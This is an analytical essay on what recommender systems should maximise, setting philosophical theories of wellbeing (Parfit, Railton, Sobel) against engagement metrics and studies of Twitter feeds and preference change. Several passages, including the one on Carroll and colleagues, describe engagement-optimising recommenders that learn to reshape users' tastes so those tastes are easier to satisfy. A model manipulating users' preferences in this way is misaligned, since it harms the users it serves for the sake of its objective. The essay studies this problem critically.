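According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of a pleasure depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. A recommender would have to maximise the balance of pleasure over pain across a user's whole life, including the hours after she closes the app. By this standard, Frank's clips do well unless something else would please him more, while Helen's news does badly and the recommender should replace it with something pleasant.

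The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* tests simple hedonism with a soul in heaven who must choose between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which has only faint pleasures but can last as long as the soul likes. If only the amount of pleasure counts, a long enough oyster life is better. By the same reasoning, enough falling boats could make up for Frank's having no friends. John Stuart Mill replied that some pleasures are better in kind than others. But if something other than pleasantness makes them better, such as nobility, it is hard to see why nobility isn't good in its own right.

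Parfit doubted that all pleasures share a distinctive feeling. On the view he called preference-hedonism, one experience is better than another if the person prefers having it. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking clearly in torment to being confused and euphoric, so by this standard the torment was better for him. Helen's grim hour may likewise be better for her than a cheerful one. But under preference-hedonism, only how her life feels from the inside affects her wellbeing, so she would be no worse off if the recommender gave her invented reports that were just as grim and she never found out. Helen would surely object, because she wants to know about the war, not merely feel that she knows.

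Desire theories can explain her objection, because they hold that a person's life goes better when the world is as she wants it to be, whether or not she notices. Economists adopted this view partly because choices seemed to reveal what people wanted, whereas pleasure was hard to measure. Parfit limited the view to desires about one's own life. If he hoped a sick stranger would recover, and she did without his knowing, her recovery would not make his life better. Helen's hope that the war will end would not count either, but her wish to be someone who doesn't look away is about her own life, and true reports help to fulfil it.

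To measure wellbeing, a recommender could add up the strengths of the desires it fulfils and subtract those of the desires it frustrates. Parfit objects with the example of a drug that gives no pleasure but causes an intense desire for another dose every morning. The supply is free and never runs out. Adding up desires implies that getting someone addicted to this drug makes her better off. A feed could work the same way. Suppose it gives Frank a craving of strength 5 each morning and satisfies it at once, while he has a standing wish of strength 200 not to be hooked. In a year the satisfied cravings add up to 1,825, which far outweighs the wish.

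A rule that ignores any desire a person would rather not have implies that pain isn't bad for someone in great pain, because she would rather not have her desire for it to stop. Parfit preferred to count only global desires, which are about a whole life or a large part of it considered as a whole. Frank's wish not to be hooked is global, but his morning cravings aren't. He is now content with how he spends his evenings and Helen wants to go on reading, so a recommender that counted only global desires would leave both of them alone.

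Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being aware of true beauty. A recommender would have to promote the items on such a list. It would recommend something better to Frank, even though he is happy as he is, and would count Helen's knowledge as a benefit to her. In *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), Parfit adds that any plausible list includes happiness among the good things and misery among the bad. The list doesn't give weights to these things, so the designer must decide how much misery an hour of learning about a war is worth.

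The usual complaint is that such lists are elitist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that an elitist theory could still be true, and that believing Frank's evenings are bad for him doesn't commit anyone to interfering with them. Parfit also described a composite view, on which wellbeing consists of engaging in worthwhile activities while strongly wanting to. Frank has the desire, but his activity isn't worthwhile. Parfit wrote sometimes of wanting the activity and sometimes of taking pleasure in it, which leaves Helen's case open because she wants to follow the war but takes no pleasure in doing so.

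| Theory | What the recommender would maximise | Frank's clips | Helen's news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure minus pain over a life | Good | Bad |
| Preference-hedonism | Experiences the user prefers to have | Good | Good if she prefers the experience, even if the reports are false |
| Global desire theory | Fulfilment of wishes about her life as a whole | Good | Good if the reports are true |
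| Objective list | Knowledge, friendship, pleasure and other listed goods | Pleasant but otherwise poor | Informative but miserable |
| Composite | Worthwhile activities that she also wants or enjoys | Poor | Good if wanting is enough |

Helen may also think that the news is bad for her but that she ought to read it anyway, just as someone might give to charity even though it leaves them worse off. A recommender that hid the news could then improve her wellbeing and still wrong her.

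### The fully informed adviser

People's desires can rest on ignorance, which is a problem for desire theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan brought up in a monastery who may stay a monk or become a cook or a gardener outside. He can't picture either job, so he stays, though he might have been better off leaving. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed an ideal-adviser theory, in which a person's good is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want.

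Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him feel worse. Railton then describes Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows and vividly imagines everything relevant about Lonnie's body and situation, and who makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

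The adviser has to say what he would want if he were about to take Lonnie's place, because his own tastes may be of no use. As Thoma noted, someone who already knew everything would not want to read. Advice can also differ from what is best. Ruth-Plus, Ruth's adviser, might want Ruth to aim for 30 minutes because she knows Ruth always overruns and thinks about 60 would be right. A designer who took 30 minutes as the best length for the evening would misread the advice.

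This theory connects a person's good to her own concerns, satisfying the "resonance constraint" that nothing can benefit a person unless it appeals to her, or would if she were rational and informed. It also makes her good a matter of ordinary fact, so Lonnie could discover by trial and error that clear fluids suit him. The "extrapolated volition" that Vendrov and Nixon wanted recommenders to serve is the same kind of idea.

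David Sobel objected in 1994 that no single adviser could have all the information. To compare two lives, she must know what it is like to live each one, and some lives depend on ignorance of others. An Amish woman who has known only her own religious community experiences her life differently from how someone who had already lived a dozen others would experience it. If the adviser lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before beginning the next and recovers all her memories at the end, she may have many conflicting verdicts and no neutral way to choose among them. Sobel also feared that an adviser so superior to her actual self might see that self's life much as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and might not want that self to live it at all.

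Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that giving someone full information would change who she is. What a person can appreciate depends on her character, and taking in what every possible life is like would alter that character. Ruth could reasonably ask why the wishes of someone so different should decide what is good for her.

Defenders can reply that the point about brain damage is weaker because Railton requires the adviser to imagine taking her actual self's place, and someone about to live a limited life has every reason to want it to go well. They can also reply that the adviser may need much less than full information. Ruth has lived through many evenings of 60 minutes and many of 120, so comparing them doesn't require knowing what it is like to be Amish. The second reply works for evenings but not for larger choices, such as whether to become someone who hardly reads.

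In 1996 Rosati proposed her own fix, which requires that the adviser's standpoint be one the actual person would treat as authoritative when thinking under good ordinary conditions. This gives Ruth a say in who advises her. But if she trusts a prudent adviser at noon and, at night, one who remembers how hard the day was, her noon and night selves still disagree, now about which adviser to trust.

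A fully informed adviser might also want something that looks worthless. John Rawls imagined a man who prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass, and in Parfit's version the man knows he could do important mathematics instead. A defender could reply that nobody thinking clearly would want this. Discussing a related theory of rationality, Parfit answered that if "thinking clearly" excludes such desires by definition, the theorist has already decided which desires are irrational. If clear thinkers merely happen not to have such desires, the theory still gives the wrong answer about anyone who did.

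The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that on a true desire theory, Ruth benefits from getting something only if she actually wants it. If she would want an opera only after learning a great deal, giving her one tonight fulfils none of her desires. Anyone who says it still benefits her is using hypothetical desires to work out what belongs on an objective list, and so is a platform that recommends what users would want if they knew more.

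### Does it matter when a benefit comes?

Critics often say that recommenders harm users' "long-term interest", a phrase that adds a claim about time to any theory of wellbeing. According to Parfit, all three families of theories accept temporal neutrality, which gives equal weight to every part of a person's future. On this view, a later benefit may count for less because it is less certain, but not merely because it is later.

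A temporally neutral observer gives the short term as much weight as the long term. In the earlier example, Ruth's video was worth 5 and her sleep 8, so the observer would have her go to sleep. If the video had been worth 9, staying up would have been in her long-term interest. The long-run criterion gives the same answers here because her plans have no bias towards the present and her δ is 1.

Parfit's main challenge came from the present-aim theory, according to which a person's reasons depend on what she wants at the time of acting. On the instrumental version, Ruth has most reason to do whatever best fulfils the desires she has at eleven at night, so she should watch. On the deliberative version, her reasons depend on what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. She may still want to watch, because present bias needn't involve a false belief. On the critical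 version, some desires can be irrational even when they rest on no mistake about the facts.

Parfit's example of such a desire is Future-Tuesday-Indifference. A man cares about his pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about any on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday, although he knows that he will suffer as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. A critic of present bias could say that Ruth is treating Wednesday as he treats Tuesdays. The comparison is imperfect, because a benefit's nearness seems a less arbitrary reason to care about it than the day of the week it falls on. But the critical version of the present-aim theory could still require equal concern for all of one's future, so someone can accept the theory and keep temporal neutrality.

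The present-aim theory challenges a common argument for neutrality, that prudence is simply rational. Prudence requires Ruth to be impartial between her present and her future but allows her to favour herself over other people. Parfit asked why reasons should depend on who someone is but not on when she is acting. If Ruth may ask why she should give up a pleasure for a stranger, she may also ask why she should give one up tonight for herself tomorrow. The obvious answer is that she will get the sleep herself, whereas a stranger's gain would not compensate her for her loss.

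Parfit (1973) compared being the same person to being a relative. A parent and a remote cousin are both relatives, but the cousin is less closely related. Likewise, a woman of 70 is the same person she was at 20, but she may share few of her earlier memories, plans and traits. If those connections are what matter, then at 20 she may reasonably care less about her distant future because her connections to it are weaker, even though distance in time doesn't matter in itself.

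This argument is a serious one for pensions but a poor defence of Ruth's late nights. Suppose her connections to her future self weaken by 2 percent a year. By the next morning they have weakened by less than 0.01 percent, so the sleep is still worth almost 8. With a β of 0.6, she values it at only 4.8. Present bias also applies its full discount at the first delay, while memories and character usually fade gradually.

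Temporal neutrality would be enough to make her choice irrational, since 8 is more than 5. Consistency is a weaker premise, which requires only that a person not reverse her ranking of two dated outcomes just because the dates have come closer. The purely impatient Ruth described earlier is consistent but not neutral.

| | Plan on Monday | Choice on Tuesday | Consistent? | Does the choice fit temporal neutrality? |
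|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient Ruth | Sleep | Sleep | Yes | Yes |
| Impatient Ruth | Watch | Watch | Yes | No |
| Present-biased Ruth | Sleep | Watch | No | No |

If consistency is a requirement, the present-biased Ruth is wrong to combine her plan with her later choice, but the requirement, like the structural rationality discussed earlier, doesn't establish which of the two she should change. Whether the combination is wrong at all can also be disputed. Under a theory on which each person should pursue her own good, two people who want the same job have conflicting aims, and few people call the theory inconsistent for that reason. If reasons can depend on the time as well as the person, conflicting reasons for Ruth at noon and at night are no more contradictory. A designer who appeals to her "long-term interest" therefore needs temporal neutrality, or something close to it, as a normative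 assumption.

### When the recommender changes the judge

Over a year, a recommender may change the preferences that would be used to evaluate it. Suppose that in January Ruth likes films and finds short videos tedious. Each quarter, the recommender can show her either one. If it shows her short videos, she gradually comes to like them and prefers them by the next quarter. After a quarter of films, she prefers films, whichever she preferred before. The invented scores below are for one quarter.

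| | Judged by her January taste | Judged by her new taste |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended films | 6 | 3 |
| Recommended short videos | 2 | 8 |
| Films she finds with the recommender off | 5.5 | 2.5 |

A year of short videos is worth 8 and a year of films 24, judged by the user's taste in January. The values become 32 for the videos and 12 for the films if we use the taste she would acquire from watching short videos. If she watches the videos and comes to prefer them, she will be glad in December that she did. She will also be glad of her choice if she keeps to films, because her taste won't have changed.

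Parfit considered a small case of this kind, in which he could go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and would regret neither. If only the preferences he ended up with counted, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. He proposed comparing how glad he would be in each case. If he would be very glad to have read *King Lear* but only mildly glad to have gone to the party, reading is the better choice. For Ruth, this rule favours the year of short videos. But a recommender could produce that result by making Ruth easy to please, whereas nobody had arranged for Parfit to be glad.

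In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model such cases by letting the function that scores outcomes change with the person's state of mind. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single course of action is best by every scoring function the person could come to have. Ruth's year is ambiguous in this sense. They also compare eight objectives and find a fault in each.

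| Objective | Whose taste judges the year | Ruth gets | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her taste at each moment | Short videos | Rewards changing her taste if the new one is easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Her taste at the end | Short videos | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Her taste at the start | Films | Can lock in old tastes, or lead her into a life she comes to hate |
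| Natural shifts | The tastes she would have had without the recommender | Films | Gives up on helping her improve on those tastes, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her taste at each moment, provided the recommender doesn't alter it | Films | May permit little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Her present taste, looking one step ahead | Films | Less capable, and can still favour clickbait |
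| Privileged reward | Whichever taste the designer considers correct | Either | Someone must choose the taste, and pursuing it may lead her away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every taste she could have | Films | Often permits only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time come closest to real-time reward, because they score each click by the user's state when she makes it. For Ruth, the first quarter of short videos is worth 2 and each later quarter is worth 8. Over half a year, films total 12 and short videos 10. Both total 18 over three quarters, and over a full year short videos total 26 and films 24. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases where a user has two possible tastes and cannot return to the original one. If the new taste yields a high enough average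 reward, a recommender that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change.

A shorter horizon doesn't solve the problem. Clickbait scores well at first but later destroys a user's trust, so only a system that optimizes over a longer period is rewarded for avoiding it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

They give two cases against letting the January taste decide, though it seems safer. In the first, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If he is already one when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him that way, and will bring him back if he recovers. In the second, which they adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one, even though he will hate being a poet once he lives as one.

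Unambiguous desirability, which resembles the rule Bernheim and Rangel proposed for conflicting choices, permits a policy only if it is at least as good as having no recommender by every taste the person could have. Recommended films meet this condition. Over the year, they score 24 by Ruth's January taste and 12 by her new one, while the films she finds on her own score 22 and 10. If the recommender could offer only short videos, they would score 8 against 22 by her January taste, and the rule would require switching the recommender off.

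The scores can't be used to determine which of Ruth's tastes should count. If the short videos were replaced with opera, which she finds tedious in January and loves by the summer, every score could stay the same, but most people would then side with her later taste. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples. Their model assumes the person's preferences are fully known at every moment, so the difficulty would remain even if someone found a way around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

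A designer may not know that a preference has changed. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that a recommender may get better at predicting someone because it has learned about her, because it has trained her to be predictable, or because she has changed for other reasons. They cite evidence that recommenders can change people in ways that improve the recommenders' performance, but that evidence comes from simulations.

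### Preferences about preferences

One difference between Ruth's tastes for opera and short videos may be whether she wanted to acquire them. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing that one didn't enjoy a certain film. Ashton and Franklin call a liking a guilty pleasure if the person disapproves of it in herself, and a righteous pleasure if she approves of it. Frank's clips are a righteous pleasure, or at least not a guilty one. Helen hates reading about the war and would think less of herself if she enjoyed it, so her dislike is a "righteous-hatred".

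People also have wishes about their future tastes. Ashton and Franklin mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. People may also care how their tastes change, and they generally welcome changes they bring about themselves through learning or experience. Because some users want to change, Ashton and Franklin object to designs that try to prevent a recommender from changing preferences or that penalise any "unnatural" change. They suggest that if a recommender could predict how an item would affect a user's tastes, it should ask her before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance.

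If Ruth says in January that she would like to learn to enjoy opera but not to lose her patience for films, the recommender has a good reason, which her viewing record can't provide, to treat the two changes differently. But someone must still decide whether her earlier or later preferences count. Asking for consent in January lets her preferences at that time govern the whole year, and by December she may be glad of her new taste and think she used to be a snob. Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences, since passing a burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy. They admit, however, that a recommender might also change a user's meta-preferences, and so obtain her approval for everything that follows.

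A designer also cannot discard every preference that a user would rather not have. Parfit's example of pain applies here too. Someone may wish she didn't need company every evening, but leaving her lonely would still be bad for her. Meta-preferences are a better guide to which tastes a recommender should cultivate than to which of a user's present wants it may ignore.

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in holding that people are more authentic when they act on desires they reflectively endorse. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but really wants to paint is to that extent inauthentic. Brown argues that recommenders make inauthenticity more likely because they rely on behaviour, which is a poor guide to what people endorse.

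For Brown, authenticity also requires self-understanding, and a recommender can help with that. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. If the recommenders had served only the wishes she could already express, they might never have prompted the thought. This counts against always judging later preferences by earlier ones, because someone may come to see that the later ones suit them better.

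A recommendation can also mislead people about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with content for conservative Muslim women. Farah infers that she behaves like a conservative and begins to avoid her conservative relatives, but the recommender chose the content because of the neighbourhood where she lives. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain what "users like you" means, although engineers can't yet provide such explanations for the most complex systems. An explanation would remove Farah's reason for avoiding her family. House could keep her discovery even if she learned that the algorithm had picked the playlists by accident, because she could check the idea against her own feelings.

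Ruth could apply the same check in December. If she learned how the feed had changed her taste and what she had stopped watching, she might still endorse her taste for short videos, or she might prefer her old taste. Her answer would be better evidence than her viewing record, but her year with the feed may have influenced it too.

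## What each way of measuring wellbeing takes for granted

Designers who doubt that viewing records reflect a user's wellbeing can ask her about a video, let her reject it, or check whether she comes back the next week. Each of these signals can supplement or replace raw engagement. Each also treats the user's response at a particular moment as authoritative, so the choice of signal partly determines which definition of wellbeing the recommender follows.

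| Signal | How it enters the objective | Whose verdict it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Item survey | A model predicts each user's answer, and the prediction gets a weight in the score | Ruth just after the video |
| Rating | The recommender ranks items by predicted stars | Ruth whenever she chooses to rate |
| Control, such as "not interested" | The platform removes similar items or gives them a negative weight | Ruth while scrolling, or at noon if she uses a settings page |
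| Return visits | Designers keep the ranking changes that bring people back | Ruth when she opens the app |
| Delayed question | A model divides her verdict on an evening among the items in it | Ruth the next morning |
| Wellbeing scale | Designers compare average scores under two versions of the ranking | Ruth looking back over several weeks |

### One question about one item

After a video, a platform can ask a small share of viewers, "Was this worth your time?" It then trains a model to predict everyone else's answer and adds the prediction to the ranking formula. In the earlier example, the filmed quarrel scored 4.84 and the cooking lesson 4.36, a gap of 0.48. Suppose viewers like Ruth would say yes to the quarrel 30 percent of the time and to the lesson 60 percent of the time. The lesson then ranks first if a yes has a weight above 1.6 (0.48 ÷ 0.3). The survey provides only the percentages,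 so the platform still has to choose the weight.

When a survey is used to measure wellbeing, the welfare criterion depends on how the question is worded. Users answer "Was this worth your time?" by judging what they have already watched. "Do you want to see more videos like this?" is about what they will watch in the future, so the answer is closer to a plan. Someone still laughing at a video at eleven at night could truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

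Questions about single items can also miss overuse. Ruth's 120 minutes might consist of twelve ten-minute videos. She could find each one worth ten minutes and still say the next morning that six would have been enough, because she regrets the total time she spent watching. A recommender that maximises the number of videos she rates as worth her time would show her all twelve.

Users who quit also distort the average. If six of ten users say yes and two of the other four then delete the app, approval rises from 60 to 75 percent, although nobody is happier with the feed.

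Ratings come from people who chose an item and cared enough to rate it, so they contain little information about people who would have avoided it. Anwar and colleagues' method relies on ratings being more reflective than choices, but even a reflective rating covers only one item. Developers also train chatbots on users' ratings of single answers. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) object in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that this treats users' preferences in the moment as a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. Ratings of single answers could have missed that loss, because each answer may have deserved a high rating.

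### What Twitter's users said about their feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares the tweets Twitter's recommender chose with the tweets users said they wanted. In February 2023, the team recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the recommender would have shown each person, and also retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Pandey and Milli, in a summary with the same title, add that participants could return for later rounds and took part 1,730 times in all.

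Participants answered questions about both sets of tweets in random order. They said what emotions each author expressed, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Because the chronological feed already reflects whom people chose to follow, the comparison isolates what the ranking adds to that choice. (Over the years, the recommender also influences whom people follow, which the study could not measure.)

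| Recommender's tweets compared with the chronological feed, in standard deviations | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The recommender's tweets also expressed more hostility between political sides (by 0.24 standard deviations) and made readers feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17). Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test how well their algorithms retain users. Readers did feel happier (by 0.12), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

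Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, which means they preferred it if time spent measures preference. When asked, users only slightly preferred it overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests that a similar gap arises on X because Democrats argue with posts that conflict with their values, and the algorithm learns from their replies to show them more of those posts. This explanation still needs a causal test.

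Milli and colleagues then rebuilt each person's timeline from the same pool of about twenty tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, −1 if she did not, and 0 if she was indifferent. The new timeline consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. It contained more happiness than Twitter's timeline and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility between political sides.

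However, almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while the share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed roughly the same. Partisanship fell mainly because the new timeline had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. Giving people what they said they wanted made their feeds calmer, but it may also have reinforced what they already believed.

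In another variation, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility between the sides. People then saw much less of this hostility, without seeing more tweets from their own side. Ties are common when a tweet can have only three scores, so the tie-break could change the ranking a lot. But it also added a judgement about what is good for public debate that did not come from users' own preferences.

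The study only simulated the re-ranking, so nobody has used such a feed for a month. Twitter's recommender had chosen about half of the tweets available for re-ranking, and the pool may have contained few civil tweets from political opponents. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

Platforms can't easily copy the method, because they rarely observe what users say they want. Milli and colleagues therefore say that engagement is still the main target of ranking. Stray and colleagues also report that most recommenders mainly optimise some form of engagement, although they use many other signals too. The 2026 documents from X and Meta fit this description.

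### Do people give the worthy answer?

A common objection to surveys is that people answer as they think they should. Ruth might say she wants documentaries because she would like to be someone who watches them, and a recommender that relied on her answer would suggest films she doesn't finish. Quickflix customers kept the serious films they ordered slightly longer than the light ones. If the objection is right, Ruth's clicks are a better guide to what she wants than her answers.

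The Twitter audit was open to this problem, because participants' answers did not change their real feeds, so they gave up nothing by answering virtuously. Yet many answers were not especially virtuous. Attacks on the other side remained about as common after the re-ranking, and participants slightly preferred the recommender's angrier tweets overall. By contrast, in a study by Rathje and co-authors that Milli and colleagues cite, American adults said platforms should not amplify hostile and emotional content. People may give more virtuous answers about what platforms should do than about a particular tweet, though the two studies asked different people different questions.

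Evidence from Facebook is harder to interpret. Agan and co-authors found that ranking by engagement increased users' exposure to content from their own race or religion, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. In the Twitter audit, users' stated preferences favoured their own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's party may be partly a considered preference and not just an automatic bias. But both results are also consistent with people being more ashamed to admit favouring their own race than their own party, and so hiding an in-group preference in the Facebook survey but admitting one in the Twitter survey.

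A platform could test whether people give answers because they sound worthy by telling a randomly chosen half of its respondents that their answers will determine their feeds for the next month. If that half asked for fewer documentaries than the other half, that would suggest the other half had overstated how much they wanted them.

Even an inflated answer may be useful. Ruth's wish to enjoy documentaries is a preference about her own preferences, which is a reason to offer her a documentary now and then, even though it doesn't predict well what she will enjoy tonight.

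### One trusted button

Controls avoid part of this problem, because a user who presses "not interested" expects her feed to change. But users have to find the controls and bother to use them. Stray and colleagues list "recommender controls that people use" among the field's open problems. They also distinguish feeling in control from having control, since a button that does nothing may still reassure users.

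In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020), Milli, Belli and Hardt treated value as a hidden variable *V*, which is 1 if a user values a tweet and 0 if she does not. They chose an "anchor", a behaviour they trusted as evidence about *V*. On Twitter, the anchor was pressing the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody values a tweet on which they press it. They also specified a Bayesian network describing how the variables depend on one another. Using data on millions of users, they could then estimate how likely a user was to value a tweet given everything she did with it.

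As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose users press the button on 1 percent of the tweets they don't value, whatever else they do with those tweets, and never on tweets they value. If they press it on 0.6 percent of the tweets they click, then 0.6/1, or 60 percent, of the clicked tweets had no value to them.

| What the user did | Also pressed "See less often" | Tweets not valued | Tweets valued |
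|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 0.6% | 60% | 40% |
| Replied | 0.4% | 40% | 60% |
| Retweeted | 0.1% | 10% | 90% |

The real system learned the same order on Twitter, with retweets the best evidence of value, then replies, then clicks.

The result depends on the assumption that people press the button on 1 percent of the tweets they don't value. Suppose that people who reply to a tweet they don't value press it on only 0.5 percent of such tweets, because they are busy arguing. If they still pressed it on 0.4 percent of all the tweets they replied to, then 80 percent of those tweets had no value, and a reply would be weaker evidence of value than a click. The recorded behaviour would be the same in both cases. A Bayesian network can account for a link between replying and pressing the button, but only if its designer includes one.

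The anchor also defines welfare by what people want when they press it. Ruth doesn't want to see less of a video she is enjoying at eleven at night, even if by morning she regrets watching it. The method is therefore better at finding items that annoy people than items that tempt them.

Milli, Belli and Hardt evaluate their system using established methods for assessing whether a measurement is valid, which involve judgement as well as data. They don't use engagement, because if value differs from engagement, higher engagement can't show that they measured value correctly.

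### Whether habit also brings people back

Measuring return visits requires no extra effort from users. Researchers often assume that users return because their last visit was worth it. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) uses this assumption in its model, where more relevant content leads to more frequent visits. On its own, this would make visits increase forever whenever recommendations were good enough, so the model also has interest decline with extended use.

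Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, allow for impulsive returns as well. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they distinguish an impulsive system 1 from a forward-looking system 2. They assume that both bring people back, but that the effect of impulse fades faster. In their model, the rate at which a user visits is

base rate + sum over past sessions of [*a*₁*b*₁ exp(−*b*₁*s*) + *a*₂*b*₂ exp(−*b*₂*s*)],

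where *s* is the time since the session. The number *a*₁ measures how moreish its content was for her and *a*₂ how useful, while *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the speeds at which the two effects fade. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process, meaning one in which each event makes further events more likely for a while.

Suppose that time is measured in days, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are both 0.3, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are 4 and 1, the fading speeds in the researchers' main simulations. Right after a session, impulse adds 1.2 visits a day to Ruth's rate and utility adds 0.3. A day later, impulse adds only 0.02 and utility adds 0.11. By comparing the content of many sessions with the visits that followed, the method estimates which content has a brief effect and which has a lasting one. The recommender then ranks items by the lasting effect alone.

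Agarwal and colleagues prove that a platform with enough data could recover all the parameters if four conditions hold. The two effects must fade at different speeds, the platform must already know the relevant features of each item, the sessions must be varied enough, and what the platform shows must not depend on when the user visited before. The last condition is hard to meet for a feed that adapts after every visit.

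Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users whose behavior followed the model. Ranking by estimated utility gave these users the highest utility possible. Ranking by a stand-in for engagement gave them only about half as much when moreishness and utility were even slightly opposed. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, or about a million sessions, for a single user. Someone who opened an app twenty times a day would take 140 years to reach that number, so a real platform would have to accept rougher estimates or, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest, pool users who behave alike.

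Habit also brings people back, and its effects can last. In the phone experiment, people paid to cut down were still using the apps less several weeks after the payments stopped. If each session strengthens a habit that persists for weeks, the method will count the extra visits as utility. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour. When they made the effects of useful and moreish content fade at the same speed in their simulations, their estimates of which content was which became very inaccurate.

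More data wouldn't solve this problem. The statistics can separate a fast-fading effect from a slow-fading one, but Agarwal and colleagues assume that the slow one is utility. If habit faded more slowly than usefulness, the same procedure would label habit as utility and usefulness as habit. They defend the assumption by citing evidence that utility and long-term retention are positively correlated, and they expect the method to point in the right direction on average, even if the model is only roughly correct. That may be true of platforms that disappointed users can easily leave, but it is more doubtful when people stay because their friends are there, as with the students who used TikTok but would have paid for everyone to leave it.

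Treating return visits as evidence of utility is also different from trying to maximise them. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform might raise its number of daily active users by showing content moreish enough to keep them coming back. Meta's preference for counting sessions rather than minutes makes it harder to improve the metric by prolonging a visit, but habitually checking the app would still count as success.

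### Verdicts on an evening or a month

A question the next morning can cover what questions about single videos miss, including the length of the evening. Its answer has the weaknesses of hindsight, and it doesn't identify which videos were responsible. Suppose Ruth gives 4 points to an evening of eight quarrels and four cooking lessons, and 8 points to an evening of four quarrels and eight lessons. If every video of a kind contributes the same amount, the only solution is 0 points for a quarrel and 1 for a lesson:

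8 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4 and 4 × 0 + 8 × 1 = 8.

But the second evening may have been a Saturday, when she could sleep late. The platform would need to randomly vary what it shows over many evenings to separate the effect of the lessons from that of the weekend. If the twelfth video is worth less to her than the first, it would also have to drop the assumption that the values of the videos add up.

The questions on wellbeing scales are about a person's mood or life, so the answers can hardly be used to score a single video. A platform can use the scales to compare two versions of its ranking by randomly assigning users to each and surveying both groups weeks later. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5 percent threshold, it needs about 15.7/*d*² people in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.09, like that of the phone experiment's bonus,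 takes about 1,900 people per group. If a change in ranking had an effect of 0.01, the platform would need about 157,000 people per group to answer the survey. A null result from a smaller test would be weak evidence that the change was harmless.

Each scale also relies on a theory of wellbeing. Questions about mood suit hedonism, questions about life satisfaction rely on people's own judgement, and questions about friendship or learning come from an objective list. Stray and colleagues' wellbeing theme includes mental health, belonging, personal growth, awe and entertainment, and a feed may improve one of these while worsening another. If the researchers in the phone experiment had asked only about happiness, they would have missed the improvement in concentration.

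People may not report their moods accurately. Bernheim's pilot surveys suggested that people admit to past unhappiness more readily than to present unhappiness. If researchers compared two groups of users, each shown a different ranking, this bias would cancel out if it were the same in both groups, but not if one ranking also changed what people felt able to admit.

### When to recommend nothing

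All these signals help a recommender choose among items, but the user might do better without a recommendation. Ekin Uğurel and Takahiro Yabe, in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, give two rules for when a recommender should hold back for this reason. They apply the rules to leisure trips, where net utility is the enjoyment of an activity minus the cost of getting there.

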